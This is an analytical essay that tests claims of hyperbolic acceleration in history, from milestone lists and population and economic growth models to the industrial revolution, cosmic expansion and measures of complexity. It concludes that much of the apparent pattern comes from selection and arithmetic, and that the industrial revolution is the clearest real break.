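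The memory objection is harder to apply to the deep past, because people don't forget the events of 200 million years ago in the way they forget old news. Other kinds of selection could have a similar effect, though. Young rocks and fossils survive better than old ones. Modis's list also follows the ancestors of humans, from the first mammals to the first primates, the first hominids and the split from chimpanzees. Biologists divide a family tree more finely as they approach the species that interests them, so a list of the ancestors of cattle would also show branches getting closer together toward modern cattle.

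Korotayev's other reply uses population figures, which nobody selects from memory. In 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a hyperbola to world population from AD 1 to 1958. The curve reaches infinity in November 2026, and the curve Korotayev fits to Panov's list does so in 2027. He also finds a correlation of 0.997 (1 would be perfect) between world population and the rate of milestones in Panov's list.

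He explains the link as a feedback loop. More people have more ideas, and the new technology supports more people, so each breakthrough comes sooner than the last. Alexey Fomin, who also analysed Panov's list, calculated that population grew by a factor of about 2.5 to 2.8 between one of Panov's revolutions and the next. The gaps between the revolutions shrank by about the same factor, as expected if the feedback loop is real.

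This is better evidence than the match between the two lists, because von Foerster's date was published 40 years before Modis and Panov began. But the correlation of 0.997 adds little. Any two hyperbolas with nearly the same singularity date correlate almost perfectly, whatever produced them, so only the agreement between the dates needs explaining. Korotayev himself warns against taking that agreement too seriously and says it involves "a very high degree of coincidence". The date for Modis's list would agree much less closely without that final 45-year gap.

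Population data also cover only human history. Seven of Panov's 20 milestones are more than four million years old, which is before even the longest population series that Korotayev cites begins. If population did grow hyperbolically, something in human history really sped up. That would make an acceleration in the last few thousand years more believable, but it wouldn't show that the rate of milestones measures it correctly, or that the same law held in the time of bacteria and dinosaurs.

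### Tests that could decide

Lists of milestones written in earlier centuries would be the best way to tell the two explanations apart. If Korotayev's hyperbola is real, a good list from any century should point to a singularity in about 2029, and older lists should end with longer gaps between milestones. His formula gives a gap of about 110 years for a milestone in 1800 and about 245 years for one in 1525. If the pattern comes from how we remember the past, a list written in 1800 should point to a singularity in about 1800 and end with gaps of a few decades or less.

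Schmidhuber invented a historian of 1525 and chose three events for him that made the pattern work. The gaps between the events are 48 and 24 years, where Korotayev's formula gives about 285 and 260, but the example is made up, so the mismatch isn't strong evidence that the pattern comes from memory. Modis fitted his own lists in 2002 and 2025, and each fit put the peak of change at about the time he made it. The memory explanation predicts that the peak will move with the compiler, but two lists by one man, 23 years apart, are a small sample.

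Another test would be to fix a rule before looking at any dates, then include every event that satisfies it. The rule might be to include every new energy source that reached a certain share of use. A list by Korotayev's colleague Leonid Grinin partly follows this approach, because it covers only changes in technology. Grinin counted almost twice as many transitions since the beginning of farming as Panov did, and a hyperbola also fitted his list. But he still had to judge which changes were large enough to count, so the same bias could have affected him.

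To measure how attention to the past is distributed, Samoilenko, Lemmerich and colleagues (2017), in *Analysing Timelines of National Histories across Wikipedia Editions*, collected about 17 million mentions of years between 1000 and 2016 from articles on the histories of 193 countries in 30 languages. Depending on the language edition, 60–80% of the mentions were of years since 1800, which make up only 21% of the span. Very few were of years before 1500, and mentions peaked for the years of the Napoleonic Wars and the two world wars. The true imbalance is probably a little greater, because about a quarter of the apparent eleventh-century dates were other numbers, such as heights.

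Samoilenko and colleagues call this a recency bias, and partly attribute it to their choice of subject, since many nation states are young. The figures are close to what Schmidhuber's kind of forgetting would produce. If attention fell in inverse proportion to an event's age in 2016, about 65–80% of the mentions would be of years since 1800. But a real hyperbolic acceleration ending in 2029, with no forgetting, would give about 66%. The study shows that writers concentrate heavily on recent times, but not how much of this is bias and how much is because more has happened. Comparing encyclopaedias from different centuries could help, because forgetting should reduce any given decade's share of mentions as it recedes into the past.

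Counts that don't depend on fame avoid the problem. One could define a milestone as each doubling of world population. The time between doublings shrank from centuries to decades, so memory can't explain the whole acceleration in human history. But population growth has slowed in percentage terms since the 1960s, and the milestone lists made around 2000 don't show this slowdown. The last two gaps between milestones were 50 and 45 years in Modis's list, and about 115 and 41 years in Panov's.

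## Do population and output follow one curve or a series of steps?

Population and economic output avoid the problem of memory, but scholars have had to estimate the early figures, sometimes from very little evidence, because nobody counted people or goods for most of history.

The population and output series are still the best evidence on whether growth accelerated smoothly or in jumps. Acceleration here means a rise in the percentage growth rate. If one accelerating curve fits the whole record, even the industrial revolution was not a break. It would count as a break if growth ran at a steady rate for thousands of years and then switched to a much higher one.

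### An equation with a date for infinity

Biologists usually expect crowding to slow population growth. Fruit flies in a milk bottle compete for food, and their numbers follow a logistic curve. In *Doomsday*, von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960) argued that people are different because they can communicate and so form coalitions, until the whole population is in effect a single player in a game against nature. A bigger coalition might cope with hazards better, so the growth rate could rise with the population.

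They made the growth rate equal to a₀N^(1/k), where N is the population and a₀ and k are constants. Multiplying by N gives the number of people added per year, and solving the equation gives the population at any date t:

dN/dt = a₀N^(1 + 1/k)

N = K/(t₀ − t)^k

K is another constant, and t₀ is the date when the formula becomes infinite. If k is exactly 1, this is the simple hyperbola.

"Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026" used 24 estimates of world population between the time of Christ and 1958, leaving out those that seemed to be copies of others. It fitted them with the formula K/(t₀ − t)^k, in which population becomes infinite at time t₀. The best fit had k = 0.990 ± 0.009, K = 179 billion and t₀ = 2026.87 ± 5.5 years, which corresponds to the date in the title. The estimates differed from the curve by about 7%. For a hundred years before t₀, the formula gives 1.9 billion people,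 close to the usual figure of about 2 billion for the late 1920s. The date has now passed, and about 8.3 billion people are alive.

Von Foerster and colleagues claimed that Charlemagne could have used the formula to predict the 2026 date to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. The claim is a little generous, because Charlemagne had no figures for world population. Modern scholars produced the estimates for his time, often by adjusting or extending each other's work. Von Foerster and colleagues also ran the formula backwards for fun. It gives 200,000 people a million years ago, which is not absurd, but it puts the first human being about 200 billion years ago, long before the Big Bang. So the formula fails in the distant past as well as in 2026.

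### More people, more ideas

*Doomsday* assumed that larger populations grow faster but did not explain in detail how. The economist Michael Kremer gave a mechanism in 1993, building on work by the demographer Ronald Lee. Roodman (2020) reviews this work in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* before proposing his own model.

Let P be the population and A the level of technology. The amount of land is fixed, so each extra worker adds less than the one before:

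output = A × P^(1 − λ)

Here λ is land's share in production, and a third is a convenient value for a farming society. Output per person is A/P^λ. In Thomas Malthus's theory, population grows until output per person falls to subsistence and then stays there. P^λ must therefore rise in proportion to A, so population grows 1/λ times as fast as technology. If λ is a third, 1% better technology supports 3% more people.

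Kremer combined this with a simple theory of invention. Each person has the same small chance of a useful idea, and everyone can use an idea at once, which is not true of a field or a plough. The growth rate of technology is then proportional to population, say gP. Since population grows 1/λ times as fast:

growth rate of population = (g/λ)P

dP/dt = kP², where k now stands for g/λ

This is the equation of a hyperbola. Twice as many people have twice as many ideas a year, so technology improves twice as fast, and the number of people it can feed grows twice as fast too.

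A more general version of the model uses dA/dt = gPA^c for the production of ideas. The exponent c is 1 in the simple version. It is lower if people find the easiest ideas first, so that each discovery makes the next one harder. The growth rate of population is then proportional to P^B, where

B = 1 − λ(1 − c)

B measures how strongly growth responds to size. Growth is exponential when B is 0 and exactly hyperbolic when B is 1. Any positive B makes size reach infinity in a finite time, though a smaller B gives a gentler acceleration.

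Nicholas Bloom and three colleagues studied research in the United States between 1930 and 2015, and Roodman converts their results into a c of about −2.1. If λ is a third, B is then about −0.03 and growth would not accelerate. But Roodman gives natural resources a share of only a tenth, which would make B about 0.7. So the same evidence about research can imply either steady growth or an explosion, depending on how much land limits production. Modern American research statistics are also weak evidence about ancient farmers.

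Kremer tested his theory on population estimates going back a million years by comparing the population at each date with the growth rate that followed. Roodman reports that Kremer's estimates of B included 1.03 and 1.22. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* found a similar pattern for the world economy, with growth rates rising roughly in proportion to its size. This isn't independent support, because the output figures come from the economist Brad De Long, who derived the early ones from the population series that Kremer used.

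### Hanson's growth modes

Many historians divide the past into hunting, farming and industry. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, Hanson (1998) turned this division into a model in which each period, or growth mode, has its own constant growth rate. He used De Long's output series but replaced the oldest population figures, which gave him 54 data points from two million BC to AD 2000. The figures below are from his May 2000 revision. He published a substantially newer version that October.

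Hanson first added several exponential curves together. The slowest dominates at first, and each faster one starts from almost nothing and eventually overtakes the slower ones. He needed four curves, with doubling times of 230,000, 860, 58 and 15 years. The 58-year curve, which dominated from 1730 to 1903, had no obvious meaning and seemed to be needed only because the change from farming to industry was too gradual for the other curves to match.

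He therefore tried another way of combining an old mode x with a new mode y:

output = (x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

If a is 1, the formula is ordinary addition. If a is very large, the economy switches suddenly to the larger mode, and if a is close to 0, the transition is very slow. Economists call this a constant elasticity of substitution (CES) formula, and Hanson used it to describe history with three modes.

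| Mode | Doubling time | When it became the largest |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | start of the data, two million BC |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 |

The best value of a was 2.4 for the change to farming and 0.094 for the change to industry. Hanson's explanation is that farmers and hunters competed for the same land, while industry and farming complemented each other. The world economy has never doubled in 6.3 years. In the model, it was still halfway between modes in 2000, when the actual doubling time was about 15 years.

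Hanson fitted the logarithm of output, with an average error of 1.8% for a sum of four curves and 1.7% for the CES model. The best hyperbola had an error of 10% and became infinite in 2004. This comparison unfairly favours Hanson's growth-mode models, because each has eight adjustable numbers and a hyperbola has two or three. More adjustable numbers almost always give a closer fit, even when the model is wrong.

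As a better test, Hanson refitted both models using only data up to 1900 and compared their forecasts for 2000 with what happened. The added curves predicted that output would grow 35-fold in the twentieth century, and it grew 37-fold. The CES model predicted only 22-fold growth, mainly because it put the transition to industry in 2060 instead of 2020. But it gave almost the same doubling time for industry, 6.4 years. Hanson concluded that such models estimate growth rates more reliably than dates. The 35-fold forecast is impressive, but he already knew how the century had turned out when he chose the form of the models.

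The CES model implies that world output grew by a factor of 2.7 between 2000 and 2019, with annual growth rising from about 5% to 5.5%. The four added curves imply a factor of about 2.4. Output actually doubled, though the allowance in De Long's series for better and more varied goods would raise that to about 2.3. The added curves were close again, while the CES model, which Hanson preferred, was too low for the twentieth century and too high afterwards.

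Roodman objects to Hanson's approach mainly on theoretical grounds, because taken literally it implies that the seeds of every economic revolution were already present two million years ago. If industry produced about a trillion dollars a year in 1903 and had always doubled every 15 years, it would have produced about one dollar a year around 1300. Hanson suggests a more plausible reading, in which a new mode becomes possible only when the economy reaches a certain size, density or level of technology. But his equations don't include such a threshold, so they describe the steps without explaining why they happened when they did.

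### Roodman's random growth

Real history has plagues, wars and lucky inventions, and their effects last. A plague that halves output also leaves fewer people to invent things, so growth is slower for centuries afterwards. Most earlier studies drew a smooth curve and treated every departure from it as a separate error. Roodman instead built the shocks into the growth process, using mathematics that economists had developed for share prices:

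dY = (sY^(1+B) + δY)dt + random shocks

Y is gross world product, the value of everything the world economy produces in a year. The first term is growth from reinvested output, and B has the same meaning as in Kremer's model. The second term allows for steady loss, such as forgotten knowledge. The shocks occur at every moment, and each one changes the level from which output then grows. The model covers both accelerating growth (B above 0) and exponential growth, so fitting it to the data can show which one matches better.

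Roodman's preferred data run from 10,000 BC, when 4 million people lived on $400 a year each, or $1.6 billion in all, to 2019, when world output was $73.6 trillion. Between 10,000 BC and 1500, he had income estimates for only AD 1 and 1000, and he filled the gaps by assuming that income moved with population. The early part is therefore mostly a population series.

The best fit has B = 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05, which means that each doubling of the economy raises its growth rate by about 46%. In Kremer's simple model, each doubling would double the growth rate. In simulations starting from 2019, output becomes infinite by 2047 in half of the runs, with a 95% range of 16 years either way. The chance of never reaching infinity is about 1 in 10⁶⁹, but this figure reflects how strongly growth accelerates in the model and is not a sensible probability for the real world.

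The fitted model produces very different histories when it starts from 10,000 BC. Roodman shows 20 of them in his account for Open Philanthropy, the grant-making organisation where he worked. One takes off by 3000 BC, while others still have not by AD 5000. The median takeoff date is 1527. So a single process of accelerating growth does not imply that industry had to arrive when it did.

The forecast date changes somewhat with the data. Using annual figures after 1950, or including estimates back to a million BC, moves the median to between 2041 and 2060, while using population alone moves it to 2175. The million-year version also gives a 97.8% chance that humanity would never take off. Roodman thinks the model is incomplete, and that the arrival of language 40,000 to 50,000 years ago may have changed how ideas spread. If so, even the best single curve may need a break in prehistory.

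Roodman looked for breaks in recorded history by fitting the model only to the data before a given date and then simulating the next period. Output in 1820 was higher than in about 95% of the simulations based on data up to 1700. Output in 1870 and 1913 was also above the 90th percentile, even though the data behind those simulations included the earlier surge. If the model were right, each figure would have a one in ten chance of being above the 90th percentile, so the chance of all three would be about one in a thousand. Roodman concluded that nineteenth-century growth "broke with the past". Output since 1990 has been lower than in most of the simulations.

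The method works well only from about 1500, because earlier data points are too few for a reliable fit. It therefore cannot test antiquity in the same way.

### How much of the early record is real?

Most of the early population figures that Kremer, Hanson and Roodman used come from a 1978 atlas by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones. McEvedy and Jones called their treatment of early periods hypothetical, but wrote that "we haven't just pulled numbers out of the sky. Well, not often." In a database for climate researchers, the estimated uncertainty is 25% for 1700, 75% for AD 1 and 100% for 10,000 BC.

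*Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (Garfinkel, 2020) argues that the figures are too poor to show that growth was hyperbolic before the industrial revolution. Garfinkel traced Kremer's population estimates for 10,000–400 BC to one speculative paragraph in an older book. Everyone agrees that growth rose around the industrial revolution, so a theory that claims to explain this rise should be tested on earlier data. Using population figures up to 1700, Garfinkel estimated that B was between about −0.2 and 0.5. This range includes exponential growth (B = 0) but is well below Kremer's value of 1. Garfinkel gave this result little weight either way because he did not trust the data.

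Roodman replied that a B of 1 is the wrong target, because any value above 0 leads to a singularity, and that his own estimate for population was about half of Kremer's. Garfinkel accepted the point. Roodman had also tested how errors in the early data affected his forecast by multiplying or dividing the 10,000 BC figure by about 2.7, with smaller changes for later dates. The median date stayed between 2043 and 2050. But this test moves all the early figures in the same direction, so the shape of the curve hardly changes. An error in one important figure could matter more for deciding whether growth sped up between the first farms and the first factories.

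Paul Christiano, who also replied to Garfinkel, showed that the evidence for accelerating growth depends heavily on the population estimate for AD 1. If population grew fivefold between then and 1700, the same growth rate would imply about 13,000-fold growth over the previous 10,000 years. With 200 million people alive in AD 1, there would have been only about 15,000 in 10,000 BC, far below the usual estimate of 4 million. Growth must therefore have been slower before AD 1 than after. But if population only doubled between AD 1 and 1500, the same calculation gives 100-fold growth and a starting population of 2 million, which makes constant growth quite plausible. Christiano thought the estimates were likely to be wrong by enough to make this difference, and provisionally agreed that the figures for AD 1 to 1500 are not very informative.

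He still preferred continuous acceleration. Growth between AD 1 and 1500 was slower than a hyperbola would predict, so discarding those figures removes some of the evidence against a hyperbola. A model with separate growth modes also has more adjustable numbers, which makes any particular version less likely before seeing the data. After 1500, where the figures are better, output accelerates over several centuries, and a sum of three exponentials fits this badly. Garfinkel answered that a change from one kind of economy to another could also take centuries and need not look like a sum of exponentials. Figures from after 1500 can't be used to distinguish such a transition from a longer acceleration.

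Archaeologists sometimes use the number of radiocarbon-dated remains from a period as a rough guide to population. Garfinkel found that these records often show a surge in one region in one millennium, which researchers usually connect with intensive farming. Roodman called this his favourite part of the work and thought it quite plausible that growth comes in episodes. Christiano was less convinced, because the surges come at different times and have different explanations, and because his simulations of continuous but random growth produced similar bursts. He also doubted that radiocarbon counts track population well when people change how they live and what they leave behind.

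### Can one mechanism cover hunters, farmers and factories?

Even perfect figures would not show that more people and more ideas caused the acceleration. Garfinkel thinks the causes of growth changed too much for one equation to describe. Among hunter-gatherers, human evolution may have mattered most. Farmers cleared land, bred better crops and acquired draught animals. In China between AD 200 and 1800, much of the growth seems to have come from early-ripening rice, American crops, reclaimed marshes, terraced hills and larger markets. Research and machinery became important only later.

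He also pointed out an odd implication of Kremer's theory. Suppose the world of 10,000 BC had today's population but still lived by hunting and gathering. If ideas get even slightly harder to find as the easy ones are used up, those hunter-gatherers should progress faster than we do, because they would have as many potential inventors and more easy discoveries left. That is hard to believe of people without writing, cities or schools. Roodman replied that economists count institutions and culture as part of technology, and that larger populations try out more of them. This makes the theory more realistic but harder to test, because "technology" then includes almost anything that raises output. Garfinkel doubted that institutions accumulate the way ideas do.

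Christiano argued that the long list of causes was evidence against Garfinkel's view. If growth depends on energy, education, transport, law, finance and several other things that improve at different times, it should be fairly smooth. A sudden jump would require most of them to change together. Garfinkel answered that many of them did change within the same few centuries, and that some helped cause others, even if historians haven't fully explained how.

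Garfinkel summarizes one account of this kind, by the economic historian Robert Allen. Expanding trade raised English wages, which made it worth replacing workers with machines, and England had unusually cheap coal to run them. Higher wages and more employment in trade and manufacturing also supported literacy and numeracy. Together these conditions made industrial research profitable, perhaps for the first time. Growth then came to depend on invention rather than trade, and it spread to other countries.

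### The industrial revolution as a test case

The industrial revolution was a very local event. Garfinkel notes that China had roughly 30 times as many people as Britain and similarly advanced technology, but most of the key inventions came from Britain. If population mattered most, one would expect most of them to have come from China. This doesn't refute Kremer's equation, because it describes the world as a whole and, with enough randomness, the breakthrough could happen anywhere. But it suggests that something other than population had been holding growth back. In a more modern example, South Korea's economy may have grown about ten times as fast as North Korea's for much of their history, mainly because of their different institutions.

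A sharp local change can look gradual in world figures. If one small region starts growing much faster than the rest, its growth barely affects the total until the region makes up a large share of it. Christiano thinks most apparent jumps in world growth arise this way. In the discussion of Garfinkel's post, the economic historian Anton Howes argued similarly that a spectacular improvement in manufacturing in 1300 would hardly have changed total output, because most of the economy was farming. A smooth world curve could therefore hide an abrupt change in English workshops, so England is worth looking at directly.

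Wages are a poor guide to English technology before 1800, because plague changed them so much. When the Black Death killed a large part of the population, the survivors had more land each, so wages rose without any new inventions. *When Did Growth Begin?* (Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson, 2025) allows for these swings in its estimates of English productivity (the output from a given amount of land, labour and capital) from 1250 to 1870. It finds no productivity growth before 1600, growth of 2% per decade between 1600 and 1800, and 5% per decade between 1810 and 1860.

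We can compare these results with Kremer's simple model. On a hyperbola that reaches infinity in late 2026, population's annual growth rate is 1 divided by the number of years left. If λ is a third, technology grows a third as fast.

| Period | Productivity growth per decade, England | Technology growth per decade, hyperbola |
|---|---|---|
| 1250–1600 | 0% | 0.6% |
| 1600–1800 | 2% | 1.1% |
| 1810–1860 | 5% | 1.8% |

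English productivity was below the hyperbolic curve before 1600 and well above it later, which looks more like two steps than one smooth acceleration. The comparison is rough, since the curve is for the whole world and England led the change. The difference before 1600 may also be hard to measure, because the curve implies a total rise of about 22% in 350 years, and estimates based on medieval wages would have to be quite precise to rule that out. The gap after 1810 is much larger.

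The start date of 1600 has stayed the same across versions of the study, but the estimated growth rates have changed. The first draft, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *When Did Growth Begin?* (2021), gave 4% per decade for 1600–1810, followed by a rapid acceleration. A 2023 draft by Bouscasse and colleagues gave 3% until 1760 and 6% from 1770. The estimate for the first phase has now halved to 2%, and the date of the second acceleration moved about 40 years earlier and then back again. Growth before 1800 was slow in every version, and it began almost a century before the political reforms of 1688 that some historians credit with starting it.

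Bouscasse and colleagues also found that much of the increase in output growth during the industrial revolution came from the falling importance of land rather than from faster productivity growth. As people moved from farms to workshops and factories, the fixed supply of land held production back less. In Kremer's equations, this is a fall in λ, which lets the same rate of invention support faster growth. It also changes k, which must stay constant for growth to follow a hyperbola. If this is right, the industrial revolution changed the curve itself, which is Garfinkel's view.

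The world figures support the same conclusion, though less strongly. Growth in the nineteenth century was faster than Roodman's model would predict from earlier history, and it stayed high for several generations, which fits the definition of a break. But the transition was very gradual even in Hanson's model, which treats history as a series of steps. Holden Karnofsky, in Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth*, suggests that perfect data might show a mixture, with continuous acceleration in some periods and separate growth modes in others. That seems the best description of the last 500 years.

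The industrial revolution is therefore the best candidate for a real break in these series. It is also a better precedent for a future break than anything in the milestone lists from antiquity or the 1960s.

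## Was the Big Bang an acceleration?

Identifying an acceleration requires a rate before and a rate after. The industrial revolution has both, but the Big Bang has only the second, because no measurement reaches back before it. The science news site The Debrief explains that Einstein's equations don't fully describe the first instant. Physicists still lack the quantum theory of gravity that could.

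One can only ask whether something sped up after the Big Bang. The obvious candidates are the expansion of space, the appearance of new structures and the growth of complexity.

### The expansion of space

Expansion, like population growth, can be measured as a speed or as a growth rate. The speed is how fast the distance between two faraway points increases, and the growth rate is the percentage by which that distance increases in a given time. Cosmologists say that expansion is accelerating when the speed is rising.

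| Period | Speed | Growth rate |
|---|---|---|
| Inflation, in the first fraction of a second | rises | roughly constant |
| From then until about five billion years ago | falls | falls |
| Since then | rises | still falls, slowly |

Inflation is the best candidate for an acceleration at the Big Bang. In the usual account, space grew exponentially and distances doubled at least 80 times in far less than a second. Points moved apart faster and faster, but the growth rate hardly changed, so by that measure inflation was very fast but steady growth. Inflation is inferred rather than observed. It would explain why the young universe was so simple, but The Debrief notes that some other quantum-gravity process could have had the same effect.

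Gravity then slowed the expansion for billions of years. In the hot early universe, distances grew in proportion to the square root of time, which gives a growth rate of 1/(2t) at age t. The rate was 50% a second at one second and 0.5% a second at 100 seconds. Today the rate is about 7% per billion years.

The expansion has been speeding up again for about five billion years. Astronomers attribute this to dark energy, an unexplained ingredient of space whose density is constant in the standard model. Data from the Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI), which has mapped more than 14 million galaxies and quasars, have raised doubts about whether the density is constant. Researchers combined DESI's maps with observations of supernovae and the afterglow of the Big Bang, and found signs of changing dark energy at up to 4.2 sigma. That fell to 3.2 sigma after one set of supernovae was recalibrated.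 If dark energy is constant, chance would produce a 3.2 sigma result about once in 700 tries. Physicists usually want 5 sigma before they claim a discovery. In *Study of dynamical dark energy using DESI DR2 BAO*, Wang, Wang and Zhang (2026) tried five formulas for how dark energy changes and three sets of supernovae, and got between 2.1 and 3.7 sigma.

Specialists disagree about what the recalibration means. *Breaking Free from the Swampland of Impossible Universes through the DESI Portal* (2026) argues that the sets of supernovae now agree better, which strengthens the case against constant dark energy. *Dark Energy in the DESI Era* (2026) concludes that the evidence has weakened and depends heavily on how astronomers calibrate supernovae. *The Status of Single Scalar Field Dark Energy* (2026) describes an analysis that found no evidence that dark energy changes.

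If dark energy is weakening, the present acceleration may be fading. The recalibrated data put the ratio of dark energy's pressure to its density at about −0.80 today, compared with −1 for constant dark energy. Expansion speeds up as long as this ratio is below about −0.5, so these figures imply that the expansion is still accelerating, though less strongly than in the standard model. Without supernovae, the DESI data give weak evidence that the acceleration has already stopped. *Present Day Cosmic Acceleration from SDSS and DESI BAO* (2026) attributes this result to the way DESI groups its nearest galaxies, because an older survey with a sample of closer galaxies shows continuing acceleration.

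The expansion of the universe began accelerating again more than eight billion years after the Big Bang. This is the best-measured acceleration in cosmic history, but Korotayev left it off his list of cosmic turning points because he saw no clear increase in complexity with it.

### New structures appeared ever more slowly

In the study of the early universe mentioned above, Korotayev divided cosmic history into phases, each with its own characteristic particles or objects. The rate here is the number of new phases per year, which is 1 divided by the length of a phase. He compared it with the time from the Big Bang to the middle of the phase, and the best curve was:

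rate = 0.549/(years since the Big Bang)

The table lists all 13 data points behind the R² of 0.999996. The last column would be constant on a perfect hyperbola.

| Phase | End of phase, after the Big Bang | New phases per year | Rate × time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planck | 10⁻⁴³ seconds | 3.2 × 10⁵⁰ | 0.50 |
| Grand unification | 10⁻³⁶ seconds | 3.2 × 10⁴³ | 0.50 |
| Inflation | 10⁻³² seconds | 3.2 × 10³⁹ | 0.50 |
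| Electroweak | 10⁻¹² seconds | 3.2 × 10¹⁹ | 0.50 |
| Quark | 10⁻⁵ seconds | 3.2 × 10¹² | 0.50 |
| Hadron (includes protons and neutrons) | 1 second | 3.2 × 10⁷ | 0.50 |
| Lepton (includes electrons) | 10 seconds | 3.5 × 10⁶ | 0.61 |
| First atomic nuclei | 1,000 seconds | 32,000 | 0.51 |
| Photon | 18,000 years | 5.6 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.50 |
| First atoms | 370,000 years | 2.8 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.55 |
| Dark ages, before stars | 150 million years | 6.7 × 10⁻⁹ | 0.50 |
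| First stars and galaxies | 1 billion years | 1.2 × 10⁻⁹ | 0.68 |
| Later stars, first planets | 9.2 billion years | 1.2 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.62 |

The last column is nearly constant, but it would be for almost any dates spread this widely. Suppose a phase ends k times as long after the Big Bang as it began. Dividing its midpoint by its length gives

rate × time = (k + 1)/(2(k − 1))

This is 0.61 if k is 10, 0.51 if k is 100, and practically 0.50 for anything above 1,000. In Korotayev's list, k is at least 10 in eleven of the thirteen phases and never less than 6, so the actual dates barely matter. Arbitrary boundaries at one second, one hour, one year, one million years and ten billion years would give 0.500 for every phase between them, and would fit a hyperbola better than the real list does.

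Korotayev's paper concedes that "the correlation seems too good" and that it follows from the definition of the rate. It therefore offers another test, which numbers the events in order and checks whether each event's time is the same multiple of the previous one's. With ten events, the R² is 0.97 and the typical multiple is about 40 million. This high R² is also weak evidence, because the times of events listed in date order always rise with their number. The multiples between successive boundaries in the table run from about 7 to 10²⁰.

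Korotayev also reports that adding the two transitions he left out hardly affects the main result. One is when dark energy came to outweigh matter, 9.8 billion years after the Big Bang. Including it would create a phase of only 600 million years, with a rate almost thirty times what the curve predicts. Yet R² would still be above 0.999, so the test can't detect even a large departure from the curve.

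The slowdown is real, though, and can be seen in the temperature of the universe without choosing any events. For the first tens of thousands of years, the temperature fell in proportion to 1 divided by the square root of the universe's age. It halved between one second and four seconds, again by 16 seconds, and again by 64, so each halving took four times as long as the last. Cooling also explains why new structures appeared, since quarks could combine into protons, and nuclei could hold electrons, only once the surroundings were cool enough. Korotayev uses this link between cooling and new structures to defend his curve against the charge of numerology. The link supports the slowdown well, but it doesn't support the curve's near-perfect fit.

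By this account, the Big Bang started a deceleration, and the acceleration occurred in the history of life on Earth. Modis's list gives the opposite impression because it has a single event where Korotayev counts eight phases in the first 1,000 seconds. Korotayev's first rate is about 10⁶⁰ times Modis's.

### Measuring complexity by energy

Counting new structures gives equal weight to a proton and a galaxy. A measure of complexity might avoid this problem and would also allow comparisons with animals and machines. Chaisson (2012), in *A Singular Universe of Many Singularities*, proposes energy rate density, the energy that flows through each gram of a system per second. The Sun gives off about 4 × 10³³ ergs (ten-millionths of a joule) per second and has a mass of 2 × 10³³ grams, so its energy rate density is about 2 ergs per second per gram. For a person who weighs 70 kilograms and eats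 2,700 kilocalories a day, the figure is about 20,000.

| System | Energy rate density (ergs per second per gram) |
|---|---|
| Milky Way | 0.1 |
| Sun | 2 |
| Plants | roughly 1,000–10,000 |
| Animals | 3,000–100,000 |
| Human brain | 150,000 |
| Hunter-gatherer society | 30,000 |
| Early farming society | 100,000 |
| World society today | 500,000 |
| Car | 1,000,000 |
| Boeing 747 | 27,000,000 |

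Chaisson plots such values against the date when each kind of system first appeared. The curve rises slowly for galaxies and stars, faster for plants and animals, and fastest for societies and machines. It shows an acceleration over cosmic history as a whole, but it is flat near the Big Bang.

The curve may not show complexity. A review in American Scientist credits Chaisson with giving a definition of complexity that covers both stars and organisms, which many writers on the subject leave out. But he chose his measure partly because it ranks life above stars. He rejects total energy because a star has more of it than an amoeba, and he takes it as certain that living things are more complicated than lifeless ones. The ranking is therefore not independent evidence that complexity rose from stars to life.

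The ranking of living and artificial things is also odd. Modis, commenting on Chaisson's chapter, called the measure the best attempt he had seen, but objected that nobody would accept that a jet engine is 1,000 times more complex than a mammal. He made the same objection to Chaisson's figures for cycling (200,000) and playing the violin (50,000). Chaisson would reply that complex functions need more energy. He notes that flying animals and machines have especially high values, and suggests that moving in three dimensions is more complex.

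Computers are a harder case for Chaisson. Energy rate density was 64,000 for ENIAC, a room-sized machine of the 1940s, 320,000 for the Cray-1 supercomputer of the 1970s, and 280,000 for a laptop around 2010. Chaisson suggests that its rise may be the reason for Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. But it rose only about fourfold in over sixty years, and fell slightly after the Cray-1, while transistor counts grew enormously. Engineers improved computers mostly by getting more calculation out of each unit of energy, which energy rate density doesn't measure.

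A system can also have a high energy flow and little structure, or the reverse. *Comment on "Simple Measure of Complexity"* (1999), which criticizes a different measure, points out that systems far from equilibrium can be simple and systems in equilibrium can be complex. A candle flame is hot gas with very little structure, yet far more energy passes through each gram of it than through each gram of an airliner. A dry seed uses almost no energy but contains the instructions for a whole plant.

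The result also depends on which mass is counted. For societies, Chaisson divides by the mass of the people and leaves out their buildings and roads, but for cars he includes the metal. Counting the buildings would lower the figure for modern society considerably. Energy rate density is useful for tracking how intensively systems use energy, and it rises sharply over human history, but it doesn't give a common scale for measuring the complexity of a galaxy, a brain and an aircraft.

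Under other definitions, complexity follows a different curve. In Modis's more recent work, it is low in a highly ordered system, peaks at an intermediate stage and declines as disorder increases further. The universe could follow a similar path, starting and ending simple. Complexity defined this way has certainly risen since the Big Bang, but nobody has measured its growth well enough to say when it was fastest.

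### Cosmic and human events in one series

In *Evolution and Singularity*, the big historians Panov, LePoire and colleagues (2022) describe two "arms" of evolution. The first, from the Big Bang to galaxies, stars and planets, slows down, and the second, from the first life to civilization, speeds up. They find the join between the arms strangely artificial. Within each arm, new things contain the old ones as parts, so atoms contain protons and societies contain people. Planets and living things are exceptions, because they need heavy elements made in stars but don't contain stars.

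Even the formation of those elements seems to have depended on luck. Stars make carbon by adding a helium nucleus to a very short-lived beryllium nucleus. This works because carbon happens to have an energy level that almost matches the energy of the colliding pair. Without that energy level, there would be hardly any heavy elements, and life as we know it couldn't have begun. The cooling curve of the early universe gives no reason to expect the second arm.

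In *Complexity Growth Patterns in the Stelliferous Era of Big History*, Korotayev and LePoire (2025) call the picture of two cones joined at their bases an oversimplification, because it leaves out the long period between them when generations of stars built up the elements for planets and life.

Korotayev says the two arms had different causes. Cooling drove the first from outside, and new structures appeared more slowly as the cooling slowed. He attributes the second to the same kind of feedback that drives population growth, with complexity in place of people. He finds it puzzling that such different mechanisms produce mirror-image curves. This is much less puzzling once we consider the arithmetic of widely spaced dates, which produces a hyperbola on the cosmic side whatever the mechanism.

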